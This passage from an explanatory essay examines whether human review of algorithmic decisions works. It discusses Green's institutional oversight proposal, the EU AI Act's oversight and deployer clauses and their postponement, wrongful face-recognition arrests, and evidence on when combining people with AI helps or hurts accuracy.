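Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, would make an agency justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first consider whether the use is acceptable. Green would ban police face recognition because he thinks it would violate people's rights even if it were accurate. If the use is acceptable, the agency would assess how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the decision can be mostly automated.

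An agency that wants people to oversee the algorithm would also need evidence that they can. Green proposes laboratory experiments, first with laypeople, because such studies are quicker and can include more participants, and then with the professionals who would do the job. The agency would keep monitoring its staff after adopting the algorithm. It would also publish its justification and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018, in which the City Council decides.

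Under this system, a police department would have to show, before buying the software, that its analysts could reject the wrong faces on a candidate list. Many departments might fail, since the passport officers whom White and colleagues tested were wrong more than half the time, even with much better photos.

The proposal has limits. A suburb of 15,000 people cannot run its own experiments, although a state could run them for all its police departments. Laboratory results may not carry over to a busy office, so monitoring after adoption probably matters more than the initial test. A city council can also approve a bad tool after a well-attended hearing. Public approval makes the decision more legitimate but does not make the reviewers better at finding errors.

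### The EU AI Act's oversight clauses

The EU AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to write human oversight into law. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include most credit scoring and police face recognition. The rules divide responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The current text of *Article 14* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias.

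The clause requires awareness of automation bias but doesn't explicitly require anyone to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will treat the clause as merely a duty to add a warning to the instructions. The physicians in Pakistan had received far more than a warning, and many still followed bad advice. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the clause more strictly, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. That reading is reasonable, but no court has adopted it yet.

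Another problem is that the duty falls only on the provider, when at least part of it should fall on the deployer. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer influences a reviewer's workload, fatigue and accountability for mistakes, all of which can affect automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it should cover the causes of automation bias that deployers control.

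An oversight clause can require that a person be present, that the person be able to oversee the system, or that someone measure how well the person does so.

| Clause | Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4) | Overseers can understand, question, override and stop the system | Ability |
| Article 14(5) | Two people confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Presence and ability |
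| Article 26(2) | Overseers have competence, training, authority and support | Presence and ability |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer monitors how the system operates | Monitoring, but of the system and not explicitly of the reviewers |
| Article 26(10) | Police take no adverse decision based solely on an after-the-event face search | Presence of something besides the match |

None of these clauses requires anyone to count how many of the AI's errors reviewers catch. A regulator could ask for that figure as proof that oversight is effective, but a company could argue that a training certificate and a working override button are enough.

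### Two reviewers and a police search

Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a face in a database. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. "Separately" could mean that neither person knows the other's answer, but the article does not specify this.

A second examiner helps less if both examiners tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two examiners would each wrongly confirm 20% of innocent lookalikes. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the same lookalikes fool them both, the figure stays at 20%. In Detroit, an analyst chose Porcha Woodruff, and a colleague and a manager approved his choice, so the department could probably have claimed to meet a two-person rule.

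EU or national lawmakers can also exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person requirement if they consider it disproportionate. Mistakes by these authorities can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

Article 26(10) also requires police who search recorded images for a suspect's face to get authorization from a court or another authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. But they don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence". A detective with surveillance video of a robbery and no name would probably qualify for this exception. All the American wrongful arrests described in earlier sections began with a search to identify an unknown person, so a similar rule might not have required authorization for any of those searches.

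The article's ban on adverse decisions based "solely" on the search would have helped Woodruff little, because police also had a witness's identification. A European court could decide that an identification from a lineup built around a match doesn't count as a separate basis, much as the Court of Justice discounted the lender's role in the SCHUFA case, but the article's text does not require this.

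The record-keeping rules are more useful. Police must document every search in the case file and send regulators annual reports on their use of the technology. American researchers would welcome such figures. But the reports don't have to include wrongful arrests or the share of matches that turned out to be wrong.

### Proving that oversight failed

Violations of these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator would first have to prove that oversight was ineffective. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single mistaken decision rarely shows automation bias, because a careful reviewer can make the same mistake. Experts would have to examine many decisions and the conditions in which people made them. Time stamps showing that a loan officer approved 200 refusals in ten minutes, for example, would be strong evidence.

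Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months. That minimum is short for criminal cases. Christopher Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, and more than two years passed between his lineup and the ruling against it.

It can also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Out of ten women and ten men, the system selects three women and four men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This fails the provider's test, but a human overseer might reasonably conclude that a difference of one person is too small to matter. If she accepts the result, it would be hard to prove that automation bias was the reason.

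The act could even lead reviewers to distrust software too much. It mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. A provider that wanted to avoid fines could design its system to encourage overrides. This would harm the deployer and people whose correct results were overridden, such as a creditworthy applicant whom the software approved but a reviewer rejected.

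### Duties in force and duties postponed

Most of this is not yet binding. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to take effect that August. The stated reason is that technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Staff training in AI ("AI literacy") | Now |
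| Limits on live face recognition by police | Now |
| Articles 14 and 26 for credit scoring, law enforcement and other listed uses | From December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in medical devices and some other regulated products | From August 2, 2028 |
| Compliance for older systems intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030 |

According to the National Law Review, the postponed uses include credit assessment and law enforcement. Older systems not intended for public authorities are exempt for longer. If a provider has put a credit scoring model on the market before the December 2027 deadline, the high-risk rules won't apply to it until someone significantly changes its design. New copies of the same model are also exempt, so a bank could start using one in 2029 without any of the oversight duties.

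The literacy duty applies to all AI systems, but the July regulation weakened it. Organizations must now support their staff's AI literacy, but they are expressly not required to guarantee "any specific level" for anyone.

For live face recognition, a court or independent authority must be satisfied that the search is necessary and proportionate, based on "objective evidence or clear indications", according to text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This checks whether police have a good reason to search, not whether the software picks out the right person.

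The delay leaves time to improve the standards. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the standards refer to current research on automation bias, possibly with a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Ideally, they would have companies test their own oversight arrangements, but they expect lawmakers to find this too expensive to require for every high-risk system.

### What a human reviewer is for

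Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Someone the state is about to punish, or whose children it may take away, has a strong claim to be heard by a person who can understand her explanation and change the decision. She might value this even if the software were more accurate on average. Green accepts that decisions involving ethics and individual circumstances need human judgment.

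This is a good argument for hearings, but not for every kind of human review. A bank employee who confirms refusals from a list doesn't hear from the people refused. A single vague duty of human oversight can easily fail both to give people a hearing and to catch errors. A law meant to give people a hearing should require the reviewer to contact the person or read what she has written, and a law meant to catch errors should require a method that does catch them.

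People can also catch factual errors, especially if they have information the algorithm lacks. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied the child welfare tool in Allegheny County after a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They knew what the caller had reported and could look up the family's records, so they had information that the fault had not affected. Green cites this study as an exception to his general finding, but it also suggests where human oversight is likely to work.

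Another argument for human review is that someone has to be responsible. A named official can explain her decision and face discipline for a careless one, which is impossible for software. But responsibility improves decisions only if the responsible person can change them. The AI Act handles this better than many policies because its fines fall on providers and deployers, who control the design and the workload. Employers can still discipline a reviewer for missing an error that she had no time to find.

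Green's critics could also reply that officials made many mistakes before they had algorithms. Eyewitnesses misidentified people before face recognition, and loan officers had prejudices before credit scores. A system whose reviewers catch only 40% of the AI's errors may still be better than the one it replaced. This is a fair point about whether to adopt the AI, but an agency that defends its reviewers as a safeguard still has to show that decisions are better with them than with the AI alone.

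Finally, the failure of badly designed review doesn't show that all review fails. How moderators perform with 15 seconds and no context is a poor test of what they can do. Green largely agrees, since his proposal allows human oversight wherever an agency can show that it works. The remaining disagreement is about who should have to prove whether oversight works. It would be unreasonable to make a wrongly arrested person prove that a police department's analysts can't compare faces, because only the department can test them.

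A law can require such tests. American regulations require every mammography facility to follow up its positive mammograms, compare the radiologist's reading with the pathology results, and review the data for each radiologist at least once a year. If the facility learns that a patient it had cleared has cancer, it must look at her earlier mammograms again. The regulations make it harder for a facility to remain unaware that one of its radiologists is doing badly, though they don't set a minimum score.

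A similar rule for AI could require deployers to audit a sample of approved outputs and report how many were wrong. Hospitals and lenders could do this fairly easily for some decisions. Police would find it harder because they often never learn who committed the crime. Any organization could report fewer errors by auditing easy cases, so a regulator would have to choose the sample or at least check how the organization chose it.

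### When the AI is usually right

Even a well-run review can make decisions worse if the AI is much better than the reviewer. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analyzed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations.

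The effect varied widely around the average. Combining people with AI tended to improve results when the people were better at the task and worsen them when the AI was better. In one experiment on bird photos, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. In another, on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the combination 69%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

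The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study published in *Science* in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, did so 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. These figures don't show how well physicians would catch the AI's mistakes. But on cases like these, a law that requires a doctor to approve each diagnosis would give the final say to the less accurate party.

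Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and w the share of its right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. Her overrides improve accuracy only if:

(1 − a) × c > a × w

If the AI is right 83% of the time, c must be about five times as large as w, and if it is right 99% of the time, 99 times as large. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from helping to doing harm because the AI has improved.

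In 1,000 of the very hard cases, the AI would get 830 right and 170 wrong. Suppose a physician corrects 51 of the errors (30%) and wrongly overrides 83 of the right answers (10%). Accuracy falls from 83% to 79.8%. Correcting 30% is optimistic, because the physicians in Microsoft's study solved only 36% of all the cases and might do worse on the ones the AI got wrong.

Removing the physician would leave all 170 errors in place, and some of those patients could get the wrong treatment. The hospital could instead change what happens when she disagrees with the AI. If each disagreement led to a further test that settled the diagnosis, such as a biopsy, the same 134 disagreements would correct 51 errors and spoil no right answers, and accuracy would rise to 88.1%. The physician would be no better at diagnosis, but in those cases the diagnosis would rest on a test that depends on neither her opinion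 nor the AI's.

That still leaves 119 errors among the 866 diagnoses she accepted, and she has no reason to suspect any of them. If the hospital followed up a random 100 of those patients, it would expect to find about 14 wrong diagnoses. The reviewer would not have to be a better diagnostician than the AI, because they could look at how the patients' illnesses had developed.
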